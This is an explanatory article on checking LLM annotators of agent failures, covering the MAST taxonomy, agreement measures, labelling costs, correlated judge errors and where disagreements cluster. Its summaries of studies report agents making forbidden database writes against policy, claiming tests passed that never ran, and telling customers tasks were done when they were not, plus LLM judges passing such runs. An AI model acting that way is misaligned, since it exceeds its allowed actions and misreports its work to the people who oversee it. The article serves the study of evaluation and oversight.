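# Human spot checks of LLM-annotated agent failures: why they are needed, where disagreements cluster and how many traces to check

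## What does an LLM annotator of agent failures produce, and how is it compared with people?

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task over many steps, usually by calling tools such as a web browser or a code interpreter. Several agents may share one task, each with its own role. Agents fail often. *MAADBench* (Ma, Hofmann and colleagues, 2026) cites failure rates between 41% and 87% for multi-agent systems. A pass or fail verdict at the end of a run doesn't show what went wrong. The evidence is in the trace, the full record of the run's messages, tool calls, tool results and final output.

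Reading traces is slow, so researchers and developers now prompt a second language model to do much of the reading and assign failure labels. This model is called an LLM annotator, or an LLM judge in many papers. Its labels match people's most of the time, but its errors often follow a pattern, so people still do human spot checks, in which they label a sample of the same traces and compare their labels with the model's.

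### From a trace to a set of labels

In an invented run, a user asks a team of three agents, a planner, a programmer and a reviewer, for a function that returns the median of a list of numbers. The planner passes the request on to the programmer, who writes code that sorts the list and returns the middle entry. The reviewer points out that a list with an even number of entries has no middle entry. The programmer thanks the reviewer and posts the same code again. The reviewer then runs one test, on a list of three numbers, sees it pass and closes the task.

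To label this run, an annotator needs a taxonomy, which is a list of named and defined failure modes. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan, Yang et al., 2025) introduced a well-known one for multi-agent systems, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST), which has 14 modes in three categories.

| Category | Failure modes |
|---|---|
| Specification (later "system design") | 1.1 disobeying the task specification; 1.2 disobeying the role specification; 1.3 step repetition; 1.4 loss of conversation history; 1.5 unawareness of termination conditions |
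| Inter-agent misalignment | 2.1 conversation reset; 2.2 failure to ask for clarification; 2.3 task derailment; 2.4 information withholding; 2.5 ignoring another agent's input; 2.6 mismatch between reasoning and action |
| Task verification | 3.1 ending the run too early; 3.2 leaving out verification or doing only part of it; 3.3 verifying wrongly |

In the median run, a careful reader would probably mark two failure modes as present, because the programmer ignored another agent's input (2.5) and the reviewer's verification was incomplete (3.2). The reader would mark the other 12 as absent. An LLM annotator likewise gives each mode a one or a zero, and a run can have several modes. In the released MAST data, one run of ChatDev, a framework whose agents play the staff of a software company, is marked with at least nine.

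Suppose the LLM annotator marks 2.5, misses 3.2, and marks step repetition (1.3) because the programmer posted the same code twice. Compared with the reader's labels, its output has one correct flag (2.5), one miss (3.2), one false flag (1.3) and 11 correct non-flags, though two people might well disagree about 1.3. Every score below comes from counting these four outcomes over many traces.

Other annotation schemes require different labels. *Ask Your Advisor* (2026), a study of agents that learn when to consult stronger models, gives each failed run any number of MAST presence labels and exactly one primary MAST failure mode. *TRAIL* (2025), a benchmark for locating errors in traces, attaches each label to a single model call or tool call and records the error's category, the evidence for it and a rating of its impact. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025), the paper behind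 the Who&When benchmark, labels the agent responsible for a failure and the decisive step.

*AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026) uses its LLM annotator more narrowly. Its software feeds an agent a faulty tool response, such as a timeout or an out-of-date figure, and fixed rules decide whether the agent passed. The LLM only describes whether the agent noticed the fault, recovered from it, passed it on to the user or admitted uncertainty.

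### How Cemri and colleagues built and tested their annotator

The MAST team first had six experts read about 150 traces, without a preset list of failures, and note what had gone wrong. Their notes became a draft taxonomy. Three annotators then checked whether different people would apply it in the same way. In each of three rounds, they labelled five traces separately, compared the results and revised the definitions that had caused trouble. The list shrank from 18 failure modes to 17, 17 and finally 14 in the human labels that the team released.

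The annotators reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.88. Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce, with 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance level. A kappa of 0.88 is high, but these annotators had worked through the definitions together. A newcomer with only the written definitions might agree with them less.

The team then gave a language model, OpenAI's o1, the 14 definitions with worked examples. For each trace it read, o1 answered yes or no on whether each failure mode was present. The released data set holds 1,642 traces from seven agent frameworks, eight benchmarks and five underlying models. o1, rather than people, made the yes-or-no decisions for these traces, up to 23,000 in total.

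To test o1, the team compared its labels with human reference labels, which are the labels people agree on for a trace after settling any differences. With both definitions and examples, o1 had an accuracy of 0.94, recall of 0.77, precision of 0.83 and kappa of 0.77. With the definitions alone, kappa fell to 0.58. The examples evidently conveyed much of what the experts meant by their categories, so another team that reuses the definitions without the examples should not expect the published score.

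The validation sample was very small, at 10 traces according to the first version of the paper. The released human labels cover 19 traces, but every round before the last used an earlier list of failure modes whose codes do not match the final 14. Ten traces with 14 modes to judge in each yield 140 decisions. At the published rates, about 22 of those would involve real failures, of which o1 would have caught 17 and missed five, so the kappa of 0.77 has a wide margin of error.

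In the same paper, Cemri and colleagues also report a kappa of 0.79 on systems that were not used to build the taxonomy. Their introduction presents this number as support for the annotator, but section 3.4 describes it as agreement among people. If section 3.4 is right, the figure suggests that people can apply the taxonomy to new systems, but it does not measure o1's performance on them.

Other sources now cite the score of 0.77, though it was measured on a handful of traces. Stanford AIMS Lab's *MAST (Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy)*, an entry in a database of AI measurements, lists 1,242 of the o1-labelled traces and describes the annotator as "calibrated to kappa=0.77 with human experts". *Ask Your Advisor* cites the 94% and the 0.77 as the reference point for its own labels.

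### Accuracy, recall, precision, specificity and kappa

The table below illustrates these measures with counts for 1,000 yes-or-no decisions, about as many as 71 traces would give. The counts are a reconstruction from the published rates, not data that Cemri and colleagues released. The reconstruction assumes that they pooled all decisions before calculating the rates.

| | People: failure present | People: failure absent | Total |
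|---|---|---|---|
| LLM annotator flags it | 120 | 24 | 144 |
| LLM annotator does not flag it | 36 | 820 | 856 |
| Total | 156 | 844 | 1,000 |

The published rates nearly determine the counts in these cells. For every 100 real failures, a recall of 0.77 means 23 misses, and a precision of 0.83 means about 16 false flags alongside the 77 true ones, for a total of 39 wrong decisions. An accuracy of 0.94 means 60 wrong decisions in 1,000, so about 155 of the 1,000 must be real failures. The table uses 156 because that gives round numbers elsewhere.

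The Stanford entry provides a rough check on the 14.4% of decisions flagged in the table. It scores each combination of trace and failure mode as 1 or 0, and the averages for its nine pairings of framework and model range from 0.09 to 0.21. The 14.4% falls within that range if a 1 means the failure is present. In the page's legend, 1 means "correct", which makes little sense for failure labels.

The error measures follow directly.

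| Measure | Definition | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, or raw agreement | share of all decisions on which both sides give the same label | (120 + 820) / 1,000 = 0.94 |
| Recall | share of real failures that the annotator flags | 120 / 156 = 0.77 |
| Precision | share of flags that are real failures | 120 / 144 = 0.83 |
| Specificity | share of non-failures that the annotator leaves unflagged | 820 / 844 = 0.97 |
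| F1 | harmonic mean of recall and precision | 0.80 |

All of them treat the human label as the truth. But the LLM and human labels disagree on the 60 decisions in the 36 and 24 cells, and the arithmetic doesn't show which label is right in any of them.

Accuracy flatters an annotator when failures are rare. A program that never flagged anything would agree with people on 844 of the 1,000 decisions and find no failures. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by asking how much agreement the two sides would reach if each handed out its labels at random, at its usual rate:

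kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In the table, people mark a failure in 15.6% of decisions and the annotator in 14.4%. By chance, both would mark a failure in 0.156 × 0.144 = 2.2% of cases and both would mark none in 0.844 × 0.856 = 72.2%, so chance agreement is 0.745. Observed agreement is 0.94, which gives a kappa of 0.195 / 0.255, or about 0.76, compared with exactly zero for the program that never flags anything. Rounding in the published rates is enough to explain the gap between 0.76 and 0.77.

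A few points of raw agreement can thus make a large difference to kappa. *AlphaDiana* (2026), a measurement system for agents on reasoning tasks with checkable answers, compares an LLM annotator with two people on 17 error codes. Average raw agreement is 88.0%, only six points below MAST's 94%, but kappa is just 0.538. These figures imply chance agreement of about 74%, similar to the MAST reconstruction, so an annotator can exceed chance by at most about 26 points. The *AlphaDiana* annotator exceeds it by 14, and o1 did so by about 20 in MAST.

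Kappa and accuracy can move in opposite directions even when the annotator stays the same. If the number of real failures is halved to 78 while recall and specificity stay as they are in the table, the annotator makes 60 true flags and 26 false ones, with 18 misses and 896 correct non-flags. Accuracy rises to 0.96, but kappa falls to 0.71 and precision to 0.70. Kappas from data sets with very different failure rates therefore can't be used to rank two annotators, and reports should give the failure rate alongside kappa.

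### What the annotator's score can stand beside

In *AlphaDiana*, the LLM's average kappa with the two human annotators was 0.54, which looks poor by itself but is slightly higher than the annotators' kappa of 0.472 with each other. The annotators agreed on 86.8% of decisions. The LLM agreed with one of them on 84.5% of decisions and with the other on 91.5%, so a comparison with only one annotator would have given a noticeably different score.

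Mazumder and Lia made a similar comparison on 224 labels from 96 traces, with Claude 4.5 Haiku as the annotator, and calculated kappa separately for each kind of label. For how the agent recovered from a fault, the model's kappas with the two people were 0.87 and 0.75, and the kappa between the people was 0.85. For whether the agent communicated uncertainty, the model's kappas were 0.69 and 0.73, and the kappa between the people was 0.66. Separate figures are more useful than one pooled score because a developer may care about only one kind of label. Mazumder and Lia still treat the model's count of faults passed on to the user as an upper bound, because the model may flag too many.

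The annotator also scored the same traces three times and gave identical labels each time. This shows repeatability rather than agreement with people, since an annotator can make the same mistake every time.

The kind of label affects agreement as much as the choice of measure does. *Ask Your Advisor* compares its 87.5% exact agreement on the primary failure mode with MAST's 94%, but the two percentages are hardly comparable. In the reconstruction, 820 of the 940 agreements are modes that neither side marked. Exact agreement on one primary mode out of 14 does not include such easy cases, so 87.5% may well be the more demanding result.

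None of these scores covers failures that are missing from the taxonomy. Li, Bahsoon and Chen (2026), in *Why Agentic Workflows Fail*, collected 1,196 failures from public GitHub projects and 397 from the research literature, and sorted them into 65 types. When they matched these types to MAST's 14 modes, 63% of the GitHub failures and 67% of the literature failures were in types with no MAST counterpart. They then examined 50 of the GitHub failures individually and judged that MAST could not express 39 of them, compared with the 33 suggested by matching types.

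Part of this gap comes from a difference in scope. Li and colleagues include broken interfaces, infrastructure trouble and single agents, while MAST covers agents working together and distinguishes their failures more finely. Even so, a developer who runs a MAST annotator on a single agent with many tools could get excellent agreement on all 14 modes and still miss the most common fault.

### What human labels cost

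People are the reference in all these comparisons, and annotating failed runs takes them a long time. For *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, three annotators spent 30.9, 30.2 and 23.2 hours on the benchmark's 184 runs, a combined average of about 27 minutes per run. If an agent had searched the web, the annotators had to open the sites it visited to find out whether the information was missing or the agent had failed to retrieve it. Each annotator was still uncertain about 15% to 30% of the labels.

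For *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026), three hired experts marked every step that contributed to a failure and explained why. Each expert spent about 31 minutes per trace from a hand-built agent system, where traces averaged 33 steps, and about 14 minutes per trace from automatically assembled systems. All three experts read all 289 traces, which took 346 hours in total, or 72 minutes of expert time per trace.

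*TRAIL* took even more work. Labelling took 30 minutes for a trace from GAIA, a benchmark of questions for general assistants, and 40 minutes for one from SWE-Bench, a benchmark of software repairs. Four 20-minute rounds of verification brought the totals to about 110 and 120 minutes. The verifiers changed between 5% and 6% of the labelled calls in the traces they reviewed. Ma and colleagues estimated that, at a wage of $20 an hour, a trace cost about $38 for *TRAIL* and $9.20 for Who&When.

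These times come from tasks that differ somewhat from marking which of 14 failure modes a trace shows, but half an hour per trace seems a reasonable estimate for one reader. At that pace, ten traces would take five hours, and the 1,642 MAST traces would take 821 hours, or about 20 working weeks, and cost about $16,400 at the same wage. With verification as thorough as *TRAIL*'s, the full MAST set would take more than 3,000 hours.

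Ma and colleagues avoid human labelling by building tasks out of small subtasks with known answers, so a program can label every step as right or wrong. This works because they designed the tasks. Traces from an agent in ordinary use don't come with known answers.

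## Why keep checking an annotator that usually agrees with people?

Kappa is an average over many decisions, so an annotator can reach a kappa of 0.77 and still make the same mistake every time a certain situation comes up. Running it on more traces repeats the mistake. Reading a trace takes half an hour, so a team that has measured that score once has good reason to stop reading and trust the labels, but it could then miss this kind of mistake.

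### Reliability and validity

A measurement is reliable if repeating it gives the same result, and valid if the result is right. A bathroom scale that always reads three kilos too high is reliable but not valid. A developer can easily test an LLM annotator's reliability by running it again on the same traces, as Mazumder and Lia did. Testing its validity requires an outside standard, which for agent failures usually means human labels.

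Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, found that LLM judges can be highly reliable and still seriously biased. They tested judges that pick the better of two responses, and showed them each pair in both orders. A judge that ignored position would pick the first response half the time. Two judges, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored above 0.95 for agreement with themselves, yet their choices were 19 and 12.5 percentage points away from an even split, respectively. This bias doesn't carry over to failure labelling, which has no first and second response, but other biases can do similar damage, such as a tendency to approve of any conversation that ends politely.

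### An LLM judge that passed forbidden actions

Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, measured both properties on the same agent runs. The runs come from the benchmark tau2-bench, in which an agent serves simulated customers of an airline or a shop, reading and changing database records under a written policy. Im ran 90 tasks three times with each combination of two agent models and four safeguard settings, for 2,160 runs in total. The benchmark scores a run by comparing the final database and the agent's actions with an answer key. Im's LLM judge, the small OpenAI model gpt-4.1-mini, graded each transcript pass or fail twice, without the answer key.

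The judge repeated its verdict in 98.2% of runs but agreed with the benchmark's score in only 56.2%. It passed 929 of the 1,007 runs that the benchmark failed, but failed only 17 of the runs that the benchmark passed. These counts give a kappa of about 0.07, barely above chance. The judge repeated its verdict so often largely because it passed about 96% of all runs. A program that passed runs at random at that rate would repeat its verdict roughly nine times in ten.

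The benchmark can be wrong too, so Im and a colleague labelled 120 of the runs without seeing any automatic verdict. For each run, they decided whether the agent had handled the request correctly, whether it had kept to the policy, and whether it had been right to change the database or leave it alone. Im then weighted the sample to represent all 2,160 runs. For request handling, the benchmark's score matched the human labels in 81.8% of runs and the judge's verdict matched them in 58.4%. A program that passed every run would have matched them in 56.8%. The judge wrongly passed 39.9% of all runs and wrongly failed 1.8%. Since people failed about 43% of the runs, the judge passed more than nine in ten of the runs that people failed.

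Eleven of the labelled runs contained a forbidden write, meaning that the agent changed the database when it should have refused. In a typical case, a customer asks to cancel a reservation that the policy does not allow the agent to cancel. The agent cancels it anyway, and the conversation ends smoothly. The judge passed all 11 runs. It still passed all 11 when Im added the policy to its prompt, and 10 when Im gave it complete transcripts instead of shortened ones. A simple rule that uses no LLM caught all 11. It fails a run if the task called for a database change and the trace contains none, or if the trace contains one that the task didn't call for. The rule needs one fact per task from the answer key, and it doesn't check whether an expected change had the right content.

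Im also tried two stronger OpenAI models, gpt-4.1 and the reasoning model gpt-5.6 Sol, on the 120 runs. The LLM judges in the table below all read complete transcripts, so the first row differs slightly from the main experiment. The first three columns of figures cover how the request was handled.

| Evaluator | Matches people | False passes | False fails | Forbidden writes passed (of 11) | Fully correct runs failed (of 55) |
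|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4.1-mini | 60.4% | 38.5% | 1.1% | 10 | 1 |
| gpt-4.1-mini with policy | 61.5% | 38.5% | 0.0% | 11 | 0 |
| gpt-4.1 | 61.7% | 33.1% | 5.3% | 9 | 4 |
| gpt-4.1 with policy | 61.5% | 34.0% | 4.4% | 10 | 3 |
| gpt-5.6 Sol | 73.7% | 13.1% | 13.2% | 6 | 11 |
| gpt-5.6 Sol with policy | 58.0% | 0.0% | 42.0% | 0 | 40 |
| Simple rule | 76.6% | 21.6% | 1.9% | 0 | 2 |
| Benchmark's score | 81.8% | 7.0% | 11.2% | 0 | 9 |

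Sol without the policy was clearly better than the small judge, but it still passed six of the 11 forbidden writes. With the policy it caught all 11, but it also failed 40 of the 55 runs that people had judged fully correct. Its accuracy of 58.0% was almost identical to the small judge's 58.4% in the main experiment, although the small judge erred mostly by passing bad runs and Sol erred only by failing good ones. A team that knew only the accuracy could not tell whether the judge was reporting far too few failures or far too many.

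These exact rates should not be applied to other annotators. The main judge is a small model from April 2025, and all the judges come from one company. The two human annotators worked for the same organisation, and one of them was Im. They agreed on the handling of the request in 84% of runs (kappa 0.69), but their kappa on the policy question was only 0.31, even after they met to align their criteria. There were only 11 forbidden writes, so the 95% interval around Sol's six out of 11 is wide, at about 28% to 79%. Im's judges gave an overall verdict, whereas the o1 annotator built for MAST used 14 definitions and worked examples, which probably makes it less likely to miss failures.

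An annotator can also detect a failure but have no category to record it under. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied an agent that takes food and drink orders. The agent's automated quality gate flagged none of 100 conversations in which human reviewers confirmed 23 defects. In a set of 220 conversations, the LLM judge wrote a note about a suspected bug in 125, and 114 of those notes described trouble with the cart or with confirming an order. But the judge's rubric had only three categories: intent, brand voice and personalisation. The judge scored 113 of the 114 under brand voice, and the gate did not use the rubric scores at all. Running the judge again would not have exposed the missing category or the unused scores. The reviewers found the defects by reading the conversations and the tool calls.

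### How a 6% error rate adds up

Even an annotator with o1's published accuracy makes many mistakes on a large data set. Checking the 1,642 MAST traces for 14 failure modes each takes 22,988 decisions, so an error rate of 6% means about 1,380 wrong labels. If the errors split as in the 1,000-decision example, about 830 would be misses and 550 would be false flags.

If the errors were independent, the chance that all 14 labels on a trace are right would be 0.94 to the power of 14, or 42%. About 690 traces would have all their labels right, and the other 950 or so would have at least one wrong. Errors probably cluster in difficult traces, so more traces would be entirely correct and some would have several wrong labels, but the total number of wrong labels would still be about 1,380. Anyone who uses a single trace to show what went wrong in it should therefore read it first.

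How much labelling errors distort the failure counts depends on which modes they fall in. If 550 false flags were spread evenly over the 14 modes, each mode would have about 39, or 2.4% of traces. If they all fell in one mode, a third of all traces would be falsely flagged for it, and a developer might spend weeks on a fault that the agents rarely have. Overall accuracy is 94% in both cases. Labelling ten times as many traces would not help, because it would reduce the random variation in the counts but not the share of wrong labels.

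### Rare failure modes

False flags matter most for rare modes. Suppose that one mode occurs in 1.5% of traces and another in 30%, and that the recall and specificity from the 1,000-decision example apply to both. In 1,000 traces, the annotator would then produce these flags:

| | Rare mode | Common mode |
|---|---|---|
| Traces with the failure | 15 | 300 |
| Correct flags | 11.5 | 230.8 |
| False flags | 28.0 | 19.9 |
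| All flags | 39.5 | 250.7 |
| Share of flags that are false | 71% | 8% |

The annotator has the same error rates for both modes, but the rare mode is absent from 985 traces, so the annotator has many more chances to flag it wrongly than to find it. It would report the rare mode in 4.0% of traces, more than two and a half times the true rate, and the common mode in 25%, which is too low. The common mode is 20 times as frequent as the rare one but would appear only about six times as frequent. With these error rates, an annotator overstates the frequency of every mode that occurs in fewer than 11% of traces and understates the rest.

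The 71% is based on error rates measured across all modes, which may not hold for one rare mode. If the mode is easy to recognise and the annotator raises false flags for it only a tenth as often, about 20% of the flags would be false. We can't tell from the published score which figure is closer, because the score comes from a validation sample of ten traces, and a sample of that size would have an 86% chance of containing no example of the mode.

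A judge's error rates can also change with the agent. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) concludes from a mathematical analysis that these rates can depend on the traces the judge reads, so a developer can't in general assume that rates measured on one agent hold for another. The paper does not yet test this on real agent evaluations with live LLM judges. Norman and colleagues offer some indirect evidence from other tasks. Among the 21 judges they ranked by kappa, Llama 3.3 70B came fifth on MT-Bench, which uses human preferences between chatbot answers, but 20th on JudgeBench, which uses objectively correct answers.

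### Can a second LLM do the checking?

A second LLM could relabel every trace for far less than people would cost. But comparing its labels with the first model's would not reveal mistakes that both models make, because their labels would agree.

Models share many of their mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. More accurate models shared more errors, even when they came from different companies, so using a stronger model as the checker doesn't remove the problem.

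Kim and colleagues also used models to judge other models' answers. The judges overstated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially models from the same company, because a judge marks a wrong answer as correct if it would have given the same one. An annotator may likewise overlook an agent's mistake if both run on related models. *Ask Your Advisor* had people check 40 traces because its annotator belonged to the same model family as one of the agents.

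Adding more models helps surprisingly little. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The number of independent votes that a panel is worth can be estimated from the average correlation between its members' errors:

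effective votes = number of judges / (1 + (number of judges − 1) × average correlation)

The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such item. Even when the judges were unanimous, they were right only 90.9% of the time. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) used the same kind of material and found that 32 judges were worth only about two votes. People disagree on many of the items in both studies, so some of the shared "errors" may be reasonable readings that lost the vote among human annotators.

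*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) uses tasks closer to failure labelling, because the judges apply written criteria to essays, answers and dialogues. Rao and Callison-Burch measured how often LLM judges repeated the most confident errors of two classifier-like models, Jev and Perplexity's Decider. The LLM judges gave the same wrong answer for 96.0% of Jev's errors and 86.5% of the Decider's, compared with about half if their errors had been independent. More expensive models from the same companies also repeated these errors.

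In the 1,000-decision example, the annotator makes 60 errors. A second annotator with the same recall and specificity but independent errors would repeat about nine of them, and the other 51 would show up as disagreements. If it repeated 86.5% of them, only about eight would show up. The true figure for agent traces is unknown because none of these studies had models assign failure modes to traces. The 86.5% also covers only the errors about which the first model was most confident. Disagreement between models can still help a team choose traces for people to read, but agreement is much weaker evidence that a label is right.

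In one audit, LLM checkers lacked the evidence they needed. In *Action-Space Shaping for LLM Agents*, Liu, Tan and colleagues (2026) used fixed rules to sort failed runs into seven failure modes. To check the rules, they removed the automatic labels and some technical flags from the records of 150 of these runs, then gave the edited records to three LLM labellers, Qwen3, Qwen2.5 and Llama. At least two labellers agreed on a mode for 88% of the runs. But none of them ever chose a broken transaction procedure or getting stuck after a rejected call, the two modes to which the rules had assigned 45 of the 150 runs. The removed flags included the ones that define these two modes.

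The 88% comes to 132 runs, but only 105 runs belonged to the other five modes, so in at least 27 runs a majority of the labellers agreed on a mode that the rules had not assigned. For the other five modes, the majority matched the rules 77% of the time. People given the same stripped records could not have read the missing flags either, but a reviewer with the full log could have looked them up. Liu and colleagues call the exercise "not human validation" and use the labels only to compare overall error patterns.

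### The case for less human checking

Some LLM annotators, such as *AlphaDiana*'s, agree with people as well as people agree with each other. This raises the question of what a human check adds, especially when the human labels are as shaky as those on Im's policy question. Similarly, in Rao and Callison-Burch's study of long answers to everyday questions, three LLM judges matched the human label on 65% to 72% of ratings, while a human rater matched the other raters on 55%. However, a baseline based only on whether ChatGPT or a Reddit user had written the answer scored 68%, so a judge could match people on this data set without assessing the answers properly. For essays by language learners, the LLM judges matched the human label on only 14% to 30% of ratings, compared with 51% for a human rater.

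Equal agreement rates also don't make an LLM and a person interchangeable. If one model labels every trace, its biases affect the whole data set, whereas a second person will often catch what the first missed. Kohli estimates 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes for human annotators on three data sets, about twice the figures for the nine models.

A better prompt may sometimes help more than reading more traces. In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) planted faults in correct runs of a simulated support desk and asked a 14-billion-parameter model to find them. When the model saw only the customer's request and the final reply, it flagged between 34% and 76% of the faults of four types. These faults did not change the reply, so the model saw the same text as in the fault-free runs and could only guess. It flagged the fault-free runs just as often. When instructed to check each step, the same model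 flagged every fault of the four types and none of 100 fault-free runs. Mohammadi could measure the improvement because the planted faults provided exact labels. For traces from ordinary use, a developer needs human labels to find out whether a new prompt has worked.

The strongest reason to check less is the time it takes. Most teams will never spend close to the 820 hours that reading all the MAST traces would take. In *Ask Your Advisor*, an annotator labelled more than 1,600 failed runs and people checked 40 of them, which at half an hour each would take 20 hours instead of 800. They agreed with the annotator on the primary failure mode in all ten runs from each of two agent setups, but in only eight of ten from a third and seven of ten from the fourth, the team's own system. With ten runs per setup, chance could easily explain the gap. If the gap is real, a comparison of failure modes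 between the setups would partly reflect the annotator's mistakes.

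## Where do disagreements cluster?

Disagreements between an LLM annotator and people usually cluster in particular traces and failure modes. Researchers who re-examine individual cases repeatedly find the same few causes. Each cause needs its own fix, since a sharper definition won't help if the annotator wasn't given the relevant tool result.

### An audit of 45 traces

*MASIF* (Huang, Narechania and Sinha, 2026) studies local errors that do not decide a run's outcome by themselves, such as a web search for the wrong year that the agent later corrects. The LLM annotator, Gemini 3.1 Pro, found 3,044 such errors in 1,828 traces from nine combinations of agent system and benchmark, and labeled each error by step, agent and type.

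Two people then independently audited five traces from each combination, 45 in total. Both reviewed 73 of the annotator's labels, and both kept 64 (88%). Only one person rejected each of the other nine. They also found 21 errors that the annotator had missed, in 11 of the traces. Both people found five of these errors, and only one person reported each of the other 16.

People evidently agree more readily about an error that someone has already pointed out than about one they have to find, which makes misses harder to measure than false flags. If all 21 reported misses are real, the annotator caught at most 73 of 94 errors, or 78%. Only one of the two people found each of 16 of these misses, which suggests that both overlooked other errors too. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population from the overlap between two independent counts. The same calculation gives up to 34 misses here,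 depending on how the 16 were divided between the two people. With 34 misses, the annotator would have caught 68% of the errors. This estimate is rough because it assumes that every find was a real error and that all errors were equally easy to spot.

Huang and colleagues attribute most of the missed and disputed cases to evidence spread over a long trace, repeated forms of one error, and unclear boundaries.

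### Evidence far apart in a long trace

One prominent group of misses came from long software-engineering traces. An agent reported that its tests had passed when it had never run them, or continued as though it had edited a file that it hadn't changed. No single step looks wrong, so the annotator has to check the claim against all the earlier steps to notice that the test run is missing. Other errors became visible only later. For example, a web-browsing agent opened a date filter without setting the date, and the omission showed when the orchestrator, the agent that directs the others, sent it back to finish.

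These cases are hard for people too. Most of the errors that only one of the two auditors found required reading across the whole trace, so the human reference labels are least certain for these cases.

Several studies measure how trace length affects accuracy, mostly in finding the step that caused a failure. *DeFA* (2026), a method for doing this, picks the exact step in 45.8% of Who&When traces with 11 to 32 steps, but in only 17.2% of those with 33 to 130 steps. Accuracy falls partly because a longer trace has more wrong steps to choose from. A random guess would be right 5% of the time in a 20-step trace and less than 2% of the time in a 60-step trace. The method is about ten times as accurate as guessing in both cases, but a developer who relies on it will still get the wrong step far more often in long traces.

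In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) had Claude find the step where the error first entered each of 88 Who&When runs, and compared it with the step people had labelled as decisive. The two were within one step of each other in 66% of the automatically assembled runs, which had a median of nine steps, and in 45% of the hand-built ones, which had a median of 33. But the two kinds of run also come from different agent systems, and the two labels mark slightly different things. In 37 runs Claude chose an earlier step than people did, usually because the plan already contained the wrong assumption that the decisive step acted on. Some of these disagreements are therefore about where an error begins rather than what happened.

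Longer traces are not always harder to judge. *Who Broke the System?* (2026) found no clear trend with length in automatically assembled traces when using a small model, Qwen-7B, though exact steps were particularly hard to locate in very long hand-built ones. In the longest quarter of traces in each *AgentProcessBench* (2026) data set, accuracy fell more for finding the first error than for judging individual steps, and frontier models generally lost less accuracy than small open ones. Accuracy stayed fairly stable for a version of Gemini with explicit reasoning but dropped a lot for the version without it.

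A yes-or-no label for a whole trace, as in MAST, doesn't require annotators to identify an exact step, so it probably leads to less disagreement. Disagreement would be most likely on failure modes that depend on something missing or forgotten, such as loss of conversation history (1.4) and missing verification (3.2).

### Unclear boundaries between failure modes

In the median run from the first section, the reviewer tested one list of three numbers and closed the task. A person might call this incomplete verification (3.2), while an LLM annotator calls it incorrect verification (3.3). Both noticed the same fault, but the disagreement counts as a miss for 3.2 and a false flag for 3.3.

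Li and colleagues ran into this problem when they piloted their 65 failure types. Kappa was initially 0.3 to 0.4, largely because boundary cases were ambiguous and annotators read the finer categories differently. They then rewrote the definitions and added rules for borderline cases. One rule assigns a failure to the stage where the evidence shows the defect entered or, without such evidence, to the stage where it first became visible. In a later check, a second person labeled 150 failures from GitHub without seeing the earlier labels. Kappa was 0.65 for the failure type and 0.71 for whether the agent or its surroundings were responsible.

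Disagreements at the boundaries between categories often come from the labels rather than the model. In a side study in *AlphaDiana*, three people sorted short segments of traces by function, such as planning, reasoning or verification. An LLM matched the human majority on 50 of the 55 segments that had one, and all five disagreements were on the borders between reasoning, planning, verification and finalising an answer. The people agreed with each other on only 63% of the segments on average. *AgentProcessBench* reports similar trouble with exploratory steps, because the same extra search can be a reasonable attempt, a waste of effort or a necessary part of an exhaustive search.

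Two studies that checked fixed rules instead of LLM annotators show the same pattern in more detail. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, studies false success, in which an agent tells a customer that a task is done when the database shows otherwise. A set of text patterns sorted failed runs by their closing message. Phrases such as "successfully" pointed to false success, and phrases such as "I cannot" to an honest failure. A human check of 200 runs disagreed with the patterns on 17:

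| Cases | What the human reviewer found |
|---|---|
| 11 | an ambiguous message that mixed a claim of completion with hedging |
| 4 | a borderline false success with a late hedge |
| 2 | a leftover "I cannot" in a run where the agent then acted successfully |

The largest group of disagreements is partly a result of the sampling. Advani left out every run that the text patterns had classed as ambiguous, so whenever the reviewer chose that label, it counted as a disagreement. GPT-5 labelled the same 200 runs and agreed with the human labels on 83.5%, which leaves 33 disagreements. Advani doesn't sort these by cause, and there is no reason to expect the same split, because a language model, unlike a text pattern, can read a hedge in context.

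In *Human Interventions as Labels* (Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe, 2026), all seven disagreements between human checkers and a fixed labelling rule involved a clarifying question that offered a spurious option, for example by asking whether the user meant either of two drafts addressed to Sam or a third addressed to someone else. The agents received a one-line request and a workspace of three items, and had to act or ask one question. The rule, which had access to the right answer, decided whether a human overseer would have needed to step in. Two people checked it on two sets of 60 episodes, with kappas of 0.90 or more. In four of the disagreements, the people and the rule agreed that the agent had erred but named the failure differently. In the other three, the request really was ambiguous, so some question was justified.

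The taxonomy had no category for a badly worded question. Seven cases would normally be too few to show a pattern, but these share a feature that points to a gap in the definitions, and a team can check for that gap by reading the definitions.

People also differ in how readily they mark a failure, and this can change whether an annotator appears to mark too many failures or too few. The main comparison in *AlphaDiana* covers 714 paired decisions, one for each of 17 error codes on each of 42 traces. The published figures pool the codes, so they don't show which codes caused the disagreements, but they do show roughly which way the disagreements went. The counts below are reconstructed from the published rates.

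| Comparison | Both flag | Only the first flags | Only the second flags | Disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM and person 1 | 50 | 70 | 41 | 111 |
| LLM and person 2 | 88 | 32 | 29 | 61 |
| Person 1 and person 2 | 57 | 34 | 60 | 94 |

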